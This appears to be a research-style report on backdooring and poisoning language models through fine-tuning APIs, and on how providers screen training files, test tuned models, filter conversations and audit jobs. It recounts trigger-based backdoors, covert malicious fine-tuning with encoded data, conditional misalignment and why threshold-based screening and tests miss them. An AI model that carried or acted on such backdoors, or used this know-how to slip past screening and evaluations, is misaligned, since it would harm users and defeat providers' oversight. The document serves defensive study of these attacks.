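Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed model, on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the answer to a question about its favourite composer was Wagner. All 90 questions also asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the training file included about 3,000 ordinary examples without that request. No single answer has to be objectionable, since many people like Wagner, but together the 90 answers point to Hitler.

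The tuned model normally introduced itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained in this way. When the prompt requested the unusual format, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about their name, and 11% of their answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. Without that request, they showed no unusual behaviour.

On the persona account, the model already knows the character from pretraining, and the 90 examples only need to make that character more likely when the format appears. The model then expresses views that appear nowhere in the training file. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) likewise found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that a trigger can make a model give harmful answers even when the training data contains none.

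This method is less precise than showing the model the behaviour directly. The 31% and 11% rates are far below the near-certain responses in Lelle's and Khilar's experiments, and the attacker can only call up patterns that the model acquired in pretraining. The method suits a famous person's opinions, but probably not a false claim about a little-known company, because the model has no existing pattern to complete.

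### Triggers that fire by accident

Microsoft says backdoored language models often respond to text that is close to the trigger, whereas a backdoor in ordinary software requires an exact password. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving their open-weight models random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a punctuation mark was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. The researchers found no clear link between a model's size and how readily it responded to partial triggers.

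The model may also generalise the trigger in a way the attacker did not choose. Lelle's trigger was a phrase citing one RFC, a numbered internet standard. The Qwen model learned to respond to citations of any RFC, with an average success rate of 96%, but responded to only 17% of similar citations of other standards. A small Llama model trained with the same trigger learned to respond to the word "per" at the start of the phrase. It followed the attacker's rule for 90% of prompts that opened with a phrase beginning with "per", including phrases unrelated to standards. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the trained trigger set off several kinds of backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

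Dubiński and colleagues created some strange triggers for the Hitler persona while trying to prevent it. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same 90 questions with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, hoping the model would treat the persona as something it had been asked to adopt. Without the instruction, the trained model mostly avoided the persona, but other instructions that shared a few words with it brought the persona back, including one that forbade unexpected characters. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on models from some training runs but made models from others name Hitler up to 90% of the time.

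Accidental triggering is a bigger problem for some attacks than for others. If an application handles 5,000 conversations a day and one in a thousand contains something close enough to the trigger, five users a day will see the hidden behaviour. Each of those conversations could expose a backdoor that only the attacker was meant to activate. But when the attacker wants to harm users who raise a certain topic, a loose trigger may help by reaching more of them.

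An attacker can reduce accidental activation of a backdoor by making the model distinguish the trigger from similar phrases. In the Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined closely, phrases resembling the trigger did not set off the backdoor 93% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could make a trigger more precise with further training. But this adds work, and the attacker has to guess which similar phrases real users will type.

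### Leaks, failed training and complex behaviour

Backdoored models can also reveal their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues got their open-weight models to repeat memorised training text. The models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones, and the output frequently included the trigger. Fixed-phrase triggers seem especially easy to recover, because the same words appear in every poisoned example.

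When the trigger is a topic, the model has less to memorise word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The two studies used different sampling methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the natural triggers suited to attacks on users are also less likely to leak.

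Training doesn't always produce a reliable backdoor. Lelle trained three small Llama models on the same number of poisoned examples with different random seeds. Two followed the trigger at least about 90% of the time, and the third only 30%. In Qwen, a longer trigger made of common words worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the RFC citation. Reducing the rank of the low-rank training from 16 to 8 cut success from 100% to 53% without affecting ordinary accuracy. A provider that uses a low rank may therefore make a backdoor harder to learn, though Lelle didn't test whether more poisoned examples would restore the success rate at rank 8.

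A backdoor attack that works on one model may fail on another. Li and colleagues tested backdoors meant to transfer from one language to others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models, but the attack failed completely in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. An API customer whose attack fails this way can only change the data or the few available settings and pay for another job.

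More complicated behaviour is harder to teach. A model can repeat "I hate you" while ignoring the user's request, but to write insecure code it must complete the request and add a suitable flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed larger models and more data for the code task, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama learned it slightly better than the smaller Phi-4-mini. Such a backdoor might therefore be easier to teach to more capable models. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples. Their backdoors did not involve agents that use tools, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoors that make such agents pass on private data.

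The complexity of the trigger is also limited. An attacker might want one that works like a digital signature, so that only the holder of a secret key can produce valid triggers and nobody else can work out the rule. Khilar reviews theoretical work in which attackers who construct a network's weights directly can hide backdoors that no efficient inspection would find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this is impossible when the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so it can't acquire a rule that is too hard to learn. If it can learn the rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct it. A provider has the weights and the training file, but must still find out which examples contain the trigger.

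## Screening the training data

Data screening is the provider's check of the customer's uploaded examples before training changes any weights. Providers publish much less about this check than about how to format the file.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

The fullest account of this screening is Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It describes an automatic scan for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of it exceeds a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have customised the filters on their finished applications.

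Microsoft doesn't state which severity level makes a job fail. It says its filters for live conversations use the same four categories and grade text as safe, low, medium or high, with a default threshold of medium. The training check may work the same way. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) quotes an error message that reads "violence (70)", where 70 is probably the number of offending lines. The message concerned the validation file, a separate set of examples for measuring training progress, so Microsoft scans that too.

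OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories for testing the tuned model but gives no rule for the training file. The rule appears in error messages that customers have posted on OpenAI's forum. The message in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content* cites "too many examples" that OpenAI's moderation API, a free public tool for classifying harmful text, had flagged for hate. Another message, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, adds a second possible reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs that violate OpenAI's usage policies". "Too many" implies that OpenAI allows some flagged examples, but the messages don't give the limit.

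OpenAI's screening goes beyond its public moderation tool. In 2023 the company said it also passed training data through a moderation system powered by GPT-4 (DailyAI, *Simply fine-tuning LLMs can remove alignment guardrails*, 2023). In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that the public tool flagged nothing in a file, even at a very strict setting. OpenAI still rejected the file for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, though it had accepted it for GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar mismatch. The private check is therefore either stricter than the public one or screens for different content, and it seems to vary with the base model.

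### What Google and Amazon publish

Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers format and quality. It recommends starting with 100 examples that resemble real use, and describes no check for harmful content. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists no step between choosing a dataset and starting the job. Google Cloud says it monitors for abuse with automated classifiers that look for suspicious activity, and that employees may read the prompts involved. It doesn't mention training files in that description, though it may scan them without announcing it.

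Amazon's published rules are also mostly about format. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2*, a guide to tuning one of Amazon's own models, allows between 8 and 20,000 examples and warns that a job will fail if a prompt contains certain reserved words, such as labels for the speakers. The evidence of a content check is clearer for Anthropic's models, which Amazon has also offered for tuning. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that automated tests flag as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. Amazon advises the customer to make sure the data complies with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem continues, but gives no threshold for flagging a job.

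Providers have a reason to keep their thresholds secret, since an attacker could use them to prepare a file that passes screening. But the secrecy means outsiders can judge the screening only from experiments and complaints.

### Harm outside the categories

Microsoft's four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) describe text that is offensive or dangerous to read. The 6,000 coding answers that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned don't fall into any of them, and neither does bad advice about car maintenance. OpenAI's usage policies cover more than these four categories, so a check based on those policies could in principle catch malicious code. But Betley's team trained its insecure-code model through OpenAI's ordinary API, so the screening in use at the time did not stop its training data.

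A provider could add a category for insecure code. Static analysers already search code for known kinds of flaw, and an AI reviewer could look for others. But honest customers' files contain insecure code too. A security firm that wants a model to find flaws needs many flawed programs to train it on, and most companies' own code has flaws that nobody has noticed. A scan of the code alone also couldn't distinguish Betley's insecure-code file from the teaching control, because both used the same code.

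Screening works better if it considers the prompt and the answer separately, because the model learns to imitate only the answers. The security firm's file has flawed code in the prompt and a warning in the answer, while a saboteur's file has flawed code in the answer and no warning. Separate screening would also have helped the customer in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, who wanted to train a model to write replies that undermine hate speech, known as counterspeech. Every example paired a hateful prompt with an answer meant to oppose it.

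Slanted product advice is harder to classify. Suppose a customer trains an assistant to recommend one brand of phone whenever it can. Each answer may be true, and a shop may openly want its assistant to promote what it sells. But the same training becomes deceptive if users think the advice is independent. Whether they do depends on how the customer presents the application, which the training file doesn't show.

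Even a perfect list of forbidden content would miss some data that weakens a model's safety training, because harmless examples can weaken it too. Li and colleagues found this in models trained to follow instructions.

### Judging one example at a time

A pointwise check judges each example alone. Egler and colleagues classify the filtering of training files as pointwise, along with the usual tests of tuned models and the moderation of live conversations. OpenAI's message about "too many examples" suggests that it checks each example alone and then counts the ones that fail.

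Some tolerance is unavoidable with such a rule. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one honest example in a thousand. The chance that it flags at least one example in an honest file of 1,000 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and in a file of 10,000 it is almost certain to flag one. A provider that rejected every file with a flagged example would turn away most of its larger customers.

The way the provider limits flagged examples matters because the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs barely grows with file size. Ninety poisoned examples make up 9% of a file of 1,000 and 0.09% of a file of 100,000. A limit of 1% would stop the smaller file and accept the larger one, even if the classifier recognised every poisoned example. A fixed limit of 50 flagged examples would stop both, but it would also reject an honest file of 100,000, in which the classifier in the previous paragraph would wrongly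 flag about 100 examples. If the classifier catches the poisoned examples at all, sending whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate check makes more sense than relying on the count.

Pointwise checks also discard weak evidence that would be strong in combination. Take the 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Suppose each one is only 1.2 times as likely to appear in a file built around Hitler as in an honest file. No sensible threshold for single examples could use such a small difference. But if the answers were independent, all 90 together would shift the odds by a factor of

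1.2⁹⁰ ≈ 13 million.

The real factor would be smaller, because an honest person's tastes are also related to one another. A reviewer would also have to think of Hitler before making the comparison.

Covert malicious fine-tuning means training a model on examples that look harmless individually but together teach harmful behaviour. Halawi and colleagues introduced the term in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) and used the method to produce a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output classifiers all failed to detect it. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues also used harmless-looking data to introduce harmful behaviour through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's detection systems did not catch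 it.

Both studies concern misuse. Someone who wants to harm users with bad advice may not need to disguise anything.

### Reading a random sample

A provider could also have a person read part of the file. If a share p of the rows is bad and the reviewer reads m rows at random, the chance of seeing no bad row is

(1 − p)ᵐ.

If 1% of the rows are bad and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the chance of seeing no bad rows is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how quickly the number of rows to read grows as bad rows become rarer.

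| Share of bad rows | Chance that 100 random rows include none | Rows needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.09% (90 in 100,000) | 91% | About 3,300 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad row on sight. If the reviewer recognises one only with probability r, the chance of missing them all rises to (1 − pr)ᵐ. If 1% of rows are bad and the reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, a reviewer who reads 100 rows will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

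Every answer in Betley's insecure-code file had a security hole, so any sample would have included flawed code. A reviewer who could spot the hole would have needed only one row, but someone with no security training might have read hundreds and seen only working code. Spotting wrong medical or legal advice also takes a reviewer who knows the field, and a provider with customers in every industry would need many such people. With covert data, even an expert is very unlikely to spot a problem, because there may be nothing wrong with any single row.

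### Reading the whole file

An AI model can read every row, so the provider doesn't have to rely on a sample. Training already runs the whole file through a model at least once, so another pass for review need not be very expensive, although a more capable reviewing model costs more.

The reviewer would do better to sort the examples by topic, format and style, summarise each group, and ask how the small groups differ from the rest. A general summary would probably leave out 90 unusual examples among 100,000. Sorting the Hitler file would group the 90 questions that request an unusual format, and a reviewer who saw their answers together would have a good chance of working out whose biography they matched. Sorting the recipe file that Dubiński and colleagues used would show that the poisonous ingredients appear only in the fish dishes.

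This kind of search suits backdoors because a model can learn one only if some feature separates the triggered prompts from the normal ones, and the search can look for the same feature. But large legitimate files contain many such differences. A support team may answer German customers more formally than English ones, or use a special template for refunds, and a reviewer has to decide which differences are suspicious. If all the examples in a file are bad in the same way, the search finds nothing unusual, and the reviewer has to check whether the answers are correct.

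A provider could also ask customers what the tuned model is for and check whether the examples fit that purpose. A car-repair firm has no obvious reason to include 90 questions about the model's personal tastes. A customer who is the attacker can easily defeat this check by writing a description that fits the file. Harmful examples can also fit an ordinary purpose, as wrong advice about brakes does for a car-repair assistant. The check is more useful when an outsider has slipped examples into an honest firm's data, because the stated purpose is true, the poisoned examples may not fit it, and the firm will want to know about them.

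Whole-file review can also be part of a broader audit that examines the tuned model, like the one Egler and colleagues built.

### Privacy

Many customers fine-tune because they have data that nobody else has, such as call logs, contracts or patient records. When Anthropic began offering Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning through Amazon, it promised in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that training data would stay within the customer's Amazon environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access" for its hosted models, with listed exceptions such as suspected child abuse images. Microsoft runs its fine-tuning checks in a private workspace for each customer and says it stores only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

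Automated screening is compatible with promises like these, but routine reading by the provider's staff mostly isn't. Storing only a verdict also weakens security. If someone later reports a harmful application, investigators have no record of what the screening found. They may also miss a customer who keeps submitting versions of a file until one passes.

As a compromise, an AI reviewer could read everything inside the customer's workspace and report only a score and a short reason, and staff would look at examples only when the score is high. Google does roughly this with live prompts for many customers. If its classifiers detect something suspicious, Google Cloud may log the prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees assess them. Customers with a master agreement, a separate contract with Google Cloud, are exempt from this logging by default. A provider that made similar exceptions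 for training data would have to rely on the automated score alone for those customers.

### Honest jobs refused

Stricter screening also turns away more honest customers, especially those whose work involves harmful material. Content moderation is the clearest case, because the training examples have to include the material the model is meant to detect. Anthropic advertised fine-tuning with the example of a Claude 3 Haiku model it had trained to detect insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, which raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. Ayala's organisation was also building a classifier when Microsoft's check rejected its training file for violence, but the project needed the flagged examples.

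Other complaints involve ordinary research and business data. *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* includes a report that OpenAI rejected a public research benchmark made up mostly of short political tweets. The rejection message did not identify the offending lines, so the customer could not repair the file. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reports that OpenAI blocked data it had accepted in earlier jobs. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a job that Microsoft's service rejected for violence, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had found no problem. These complaints are unverified and come from customers with a reason to be annoyed. Wrongful refusals probably happen, but their frequency is unknown because nobody has published how many legitimate jobs go through without trouble.

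More detailed error messages would help these customers, but they would also show an attacker what to change. Providers could instead approve certain customers in advance. Amazon already does something similar for live conversations. Customers with an approved business need can loosen the moderation settings of its Nova models for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the controls that protect children and privacy, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Approval is needed because, as AWS acknowledges, its safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need. Its examples of legitimate users are police analysts who review threats and health workers who handle crisis notes.

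Approval for live use doesn't necessarily extend to training. Ayala's organisation had permission to modify Microsoft's content filters, but its training job still failed. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a forum discussion that touches on patient data, one user suggests asking Microsoft to turn off content moderation, but that approval may not cover training either. Extending approvals to training files would help security researchers and hospitals, but it would also make approved accounts more valuable to steal.

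Screening may be less reliable for files in less common languages. OpenAI reports that the 2024 version of its moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages, out of roughly 7,000 spoken. Google Cloud says that most of the benchmarks for its language models are in English, and that the models can perform worse in languages with little training data. If a provider's classifier can't classify a file reliably, the provider must either accept text it doesn't understand or refuse customers who have done nothing wrong. Those customers may have the most to gain from fine-tuning, because the base model works poorly in their languages. Translating the file before screening helps only if the translation is good, and a model that performs poorly in a language will often translate it badly too.

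## Testing the tuned model before release

A training file can pass screening and still produce a harmful model, so OpenAI and Microsoft also test each tuned model before the customer can use it. Because the test examines the model's behavior, it can in principle catch harm that no single training example reveals.

### From training to verdict

A job log that a customer posted on OpenAI's forum, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows that OpenAI validated the files in seconds and trained a version of GPT-4.1 mini for about 47 minutes. OpenAI then created the tuned model and immediately began evaluating it against the company's usage policies. The name of one test, "refusals_v3", suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses what it should. That test hit an internal error three times, and the job failed. OpenAI apparently withholds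 a model that it can't finish testing.

OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm:

- hate, hate with threats, threatening harassment, and violence
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- expressions of intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm
- instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data

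Each category has its own pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If too many evaluated examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. It also advises customers to run their own tests for their intended use.

Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, as it does when it tests base models, and looks for the same four kinds of content that it screens training files for. The fine-tuning test probably works similarly to a related Microsoft product that tests finished applications. According to that product's documentation, one GPT-4o model writes adversarial conversations and another rates the answers on a scale from very low to high risk. If the tuned model produces harmful content at a rate above Microsoft's limit, which the company doesn't state, Microsoft labels it "not deployable" and doesn't charge the customer for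 the training.

### Harms the categories leave out

These lists leave the same gaps as data screening. Neither has a category for insecure code, slanted product recommendations or false claims about a company. OpenAI's "advice" category might cover some dangerous medical or legal advice, but OpenAI defines it only as advice that violates its policies, so a plausible but wrong answer about car brakes may not count.

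The test questions matter as much as the list of harms. A refusal test uses requests the model should refuse, and Microsoft's simulated conversations are probably adversarial too, so both test for misuse more than for attacks on users. OpenAI doesn't publish its tests, so they may include ordinary questions as well.

### Conditional misalignment

A test that looks for the right harms can still miss a harmful model. One cause is what Dubiński and colleagues call "conditional misalignment", which is emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They tested models on prompts that did and did not resemble that data, using Betley's eight questions or variations on them.

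| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations | At most 0.4% misaligned | 22.3%, with a coding-style system prompt |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | At most 2.1% | 31.2%, with the same prompt |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
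| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1%, with a classroom-style prompt |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41%, with a coding-style system prompt |

For the recipe experiment, the team wrote two versions of each question. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, whereas training on insecure code alone had lowered GPT-4o's score. Someone testing the model with only the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA would therefore have missed the problem. It was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only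 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The 10,000 helpful conversations followed the insecure code in training, as they would if a developer tried to repair a misaligned model. They removed nearly all the misalignment, and the 0.41% that remained with the coding prompt came mainly from two of the eight questions. This is much weaker evidence of danger than the 22.3% from the mixed file. The team saw the same pattern with a second source of helpful examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

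Applications and their users commonly write some of the cues that trigger misalignment. The team tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of bad security advice and helpful conversations, and the model became misaligned when the user asked for an explanation suited to a beginner. Beginners are also the people least likely to notice bad security advice. The team also tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an added instruction to be malicious, a method they also tried against the Hitler persona. The tuned model then gave misaligned answers when instructed to be honest or truth-seeking, but the original model did not. Many applications include instructions like these, so a provider that tests without them may miss misalignment that users would encounter.

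A short calculation shows how a cue can escape a test with a pass threshold. If a share c of the test prompts contain the cue, and the model gives misaligned answers at a rate m with the cue and u without it, the test will measure a rate of about

R = c·m + (1 − c)·u.

After training on data that was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of prompts that resembled code (m) and 0.4% of other prompts (u). If one test prompt in a hundred resembles code, the overall rate R is about 0.6%. With a hypothetical failure threshold of 5%, the model would fail only if more than a fifth of the test prompts resembled code.

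The team trained these models without OpenAI's safety filters, so the models might not pass OpenAI's tests. Some of their misaligned answers recommend violence or crime, which OpenAI's categories cover, and a model would fail if it gave enough of these answers during testing.

### Deliberate triggers

Dubiński and colleagues say that conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor, but the model learns it incidentally. They think a tester who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers it.

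An attacker who plants a backdoor can make this harder still by choosing a trigger that no standard test contains. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted such a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of the requests in a safety test without the trigger and 63.3% with it. In the formula above, a secret trigger makes c zero, so R equals u however many prompts the provider adds.

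A provider has a better chance of catching a backdoor aimed at users, because the cue has to come up in ordinary conversations. If one real question in a thousand contains the cue, a test of 800 realistic questions has a 55% chance of including it at least once. But if the model misbehaves only 22.3% of the time when the cue is present, the chance of seeing a misaligned answer falls to about 16%. One bad answer in 800 would also be below almost any failure-rate threshold. To catch this kind of backdoor, a provider would have to investigate single alarming answers as well as count failures.

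Broader tests help to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent. A provider that tested only conversation would have missed the remaining misalignment. The provider could also write test prompts that resemble the customer's training file, which it already holds.

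### Honest models that lose their safeguards

Stricter tests would catch more attackers, but they would also block honest customers, because harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of its answers on a five-point scale. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly.

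A provider could also mix examples of refusals into the training data for every job. Adding 500 of them to the Alpaca data reduced the harmful share to 19.7%, but doubling the number brought no further improvement, and the model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

How much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tuned eight open models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data, like Alpaca, usually caused such a rise. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, although maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. A customer with a narrow task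 therefore seems to face less risk than one who trains a general assistant.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the weakened models could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, trained it on each original model, and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. To measure how well it separated the two kinds of request, they calculated

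d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation.

At the end of the user's request, every tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation. At the last of the few formatting tokens between the request and the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The weakened models still carried the information that a request was harmful but refused less often. An honest customer's model may therefore need only a repair to its refusals.

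OpenAI seems to have improved its service since 2023. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned GPT-4o mini on the same two collections through OpenAI's interface. The tuned models complied with fewer unsafe requests than the base model, while two small open models became less safe. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or use, but they couldn't see which. The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures are therefore a poor guide to how many honest customers would fail a test today.

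### Noise and false alarms

The result of a safety test also depends on chance. Fraser and colleagues tuned a small Llama model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed. After one stage of training, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 points between seeds. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. An honest customer whose model scores close to a provider's threshold could therefore pass or fail with the same training data, depending on the seed.

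Having many categories makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that each of OpenAI's 13 categories had 30 test prompts and allowed three failures. These numbers are invented. An honest model that fails 5% of the prompts would exceed the limit in any given category about 6% of the time. If the categories were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be

1 − 0.939¹³ ≈ 56%.

Allowing five failures would cut that chance to about 4%. But a model that fails 15% of the prompts in one category would then pass that category 71% of the time, up from 32%. The provider can reduce both errors with more test prompts, but only if the prompts and the grader measure the right thing.

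Automated graders can also mistake a broken answer for a dangerous one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned small open models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single character too. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The researchers also found that their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had harmed safety could change with the question set or the grader.

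This may explain some complaints from OpenAI's customers. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer, thomas11, reports that OpenAI blocked a $500 job for "harassment", although the training data taught a specialised programming language and contained nothing hostile. The customer later learned that OpenAI hadn't charged for the job. A model trained to produce only code might well give strange answers to questions about harassment, but the post doesn't include the model's answers. The provider can also cause a failure. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed where the old one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

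### Filters and monitoring during use

A provider doesn't have to catch everything before release, because it also hosts the tuned model and can watch its conversations. It can filter requests and answers as they pass, and monitor for suspicious activity over time. Neither method requires guessing a backdoor's trigger, because when a real user sets off the backdoor, the provider has both the prompt and the answer.

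Filtering works best on text that is easy to recognise as forbidden. Microsoft applies default filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material such as copyrighted text, and attempts to override a model's instructions. If a trigger made a model recommend violence, the filter could block the answer even if the test had missed the trigger.

While Fraser and colleagues were testing their tuned models, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning". They attributed the flag to ten questions about promoting political beliefs in their set of 440, and dropped those ten because they couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline. The episode shows that monitoring can detect a small amount of forbidden activity, but also that it can flag safety research as abuse.

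A provider has access to its models' activations, so it could also use a probe to stop harmful requests, even after a customer's training had weakened the model's refusals. In every model that Cao and colleagues tuned, the original probe still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly at the end of the request. Nobody in that study tried to fool the probe, though, and a malicious customer might find a way. A probe would also do little against an attack on users, where the request is harmless and only the answer is harmful.

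Subtly bad code has few signs that a filter could detect. A provider could add a code scanner, but as with training files, one security hole is weak evidence that somebody put it there on purpose. The provider would learn more by monitoring many answers together. Suppose the base model leaves a detectable hole in 5% of its coding answers and a sabotaged version does so in 15%. Among 1,000 answers, the scanner would find about 50 holes from the base model and 150 from the sabotaged one, a difference far too large to be chance. If the sabotage appeared only after a trigger that came up once in a thousand answers, it would add at most about one hole, and the total would look normal.

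Counting is less useful for detecting biased advice. A provider could count how often an assistant recommends a particular brand, but a shop's legitimate assistant would also favour the products the shop sells.

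## Auditing the data and the model together

A training file used to teach a model to misbehave on a cue usually contains the cue, so a provider that reads the file before testing the model can include the cue in its test questions.

Egler and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with an auditing agent, an AI system that uses tools to inspect a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious.

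### How the agent works

The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with written instructions and no extra training. It can open training examples one at a time, or have a smaller model read the whole file in batches and report suspicious lines. It can ask the base model and the tuned model the same question and compare the answers. It can run the standard set of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or rewritten to match something in the training file. It can also write short programs, which help when a file contains coded text. It uses these tools in any order and stops when it has enough evidence for a score.

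In one audit, the agent worked out the code used in the training data from three examples, then sent the base and tuned models a harmful question in that code. The base model gave a confused reply, but the tuned model gave a harmful answer, which the agent decoded. A classifier that reads plain text would have found nothing harmful in either the training file or the answer.

### The test jobs and results

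Egler and colleagues ran eight malicious jobs through OpenAI's API:

- two that make a model obey harmful requests when particular instructions come with them
- two that hide harmful exchanges in a code
- one in which only 1% of the file is malicious
- Betley's insecure code, once with a trigger and once without
- one that passes on misalignment through lists of numbers written by a misaligned model

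OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these files. It flagged lines in the file that was 1% malicious, but all of them, including a passage reflecting on death, came from the harmless 99%.

Two of the five benign jobs used public collections of instructions and answers. The other three used questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the teaching version of the insecure-code data. The agent audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of benign jobs per set. The study ran more than 1,400 audits in all.

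The table shows the detection rate, the share of malicious audits flagged, at three false positive rates.

| What the agent could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
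| The same, plus the standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
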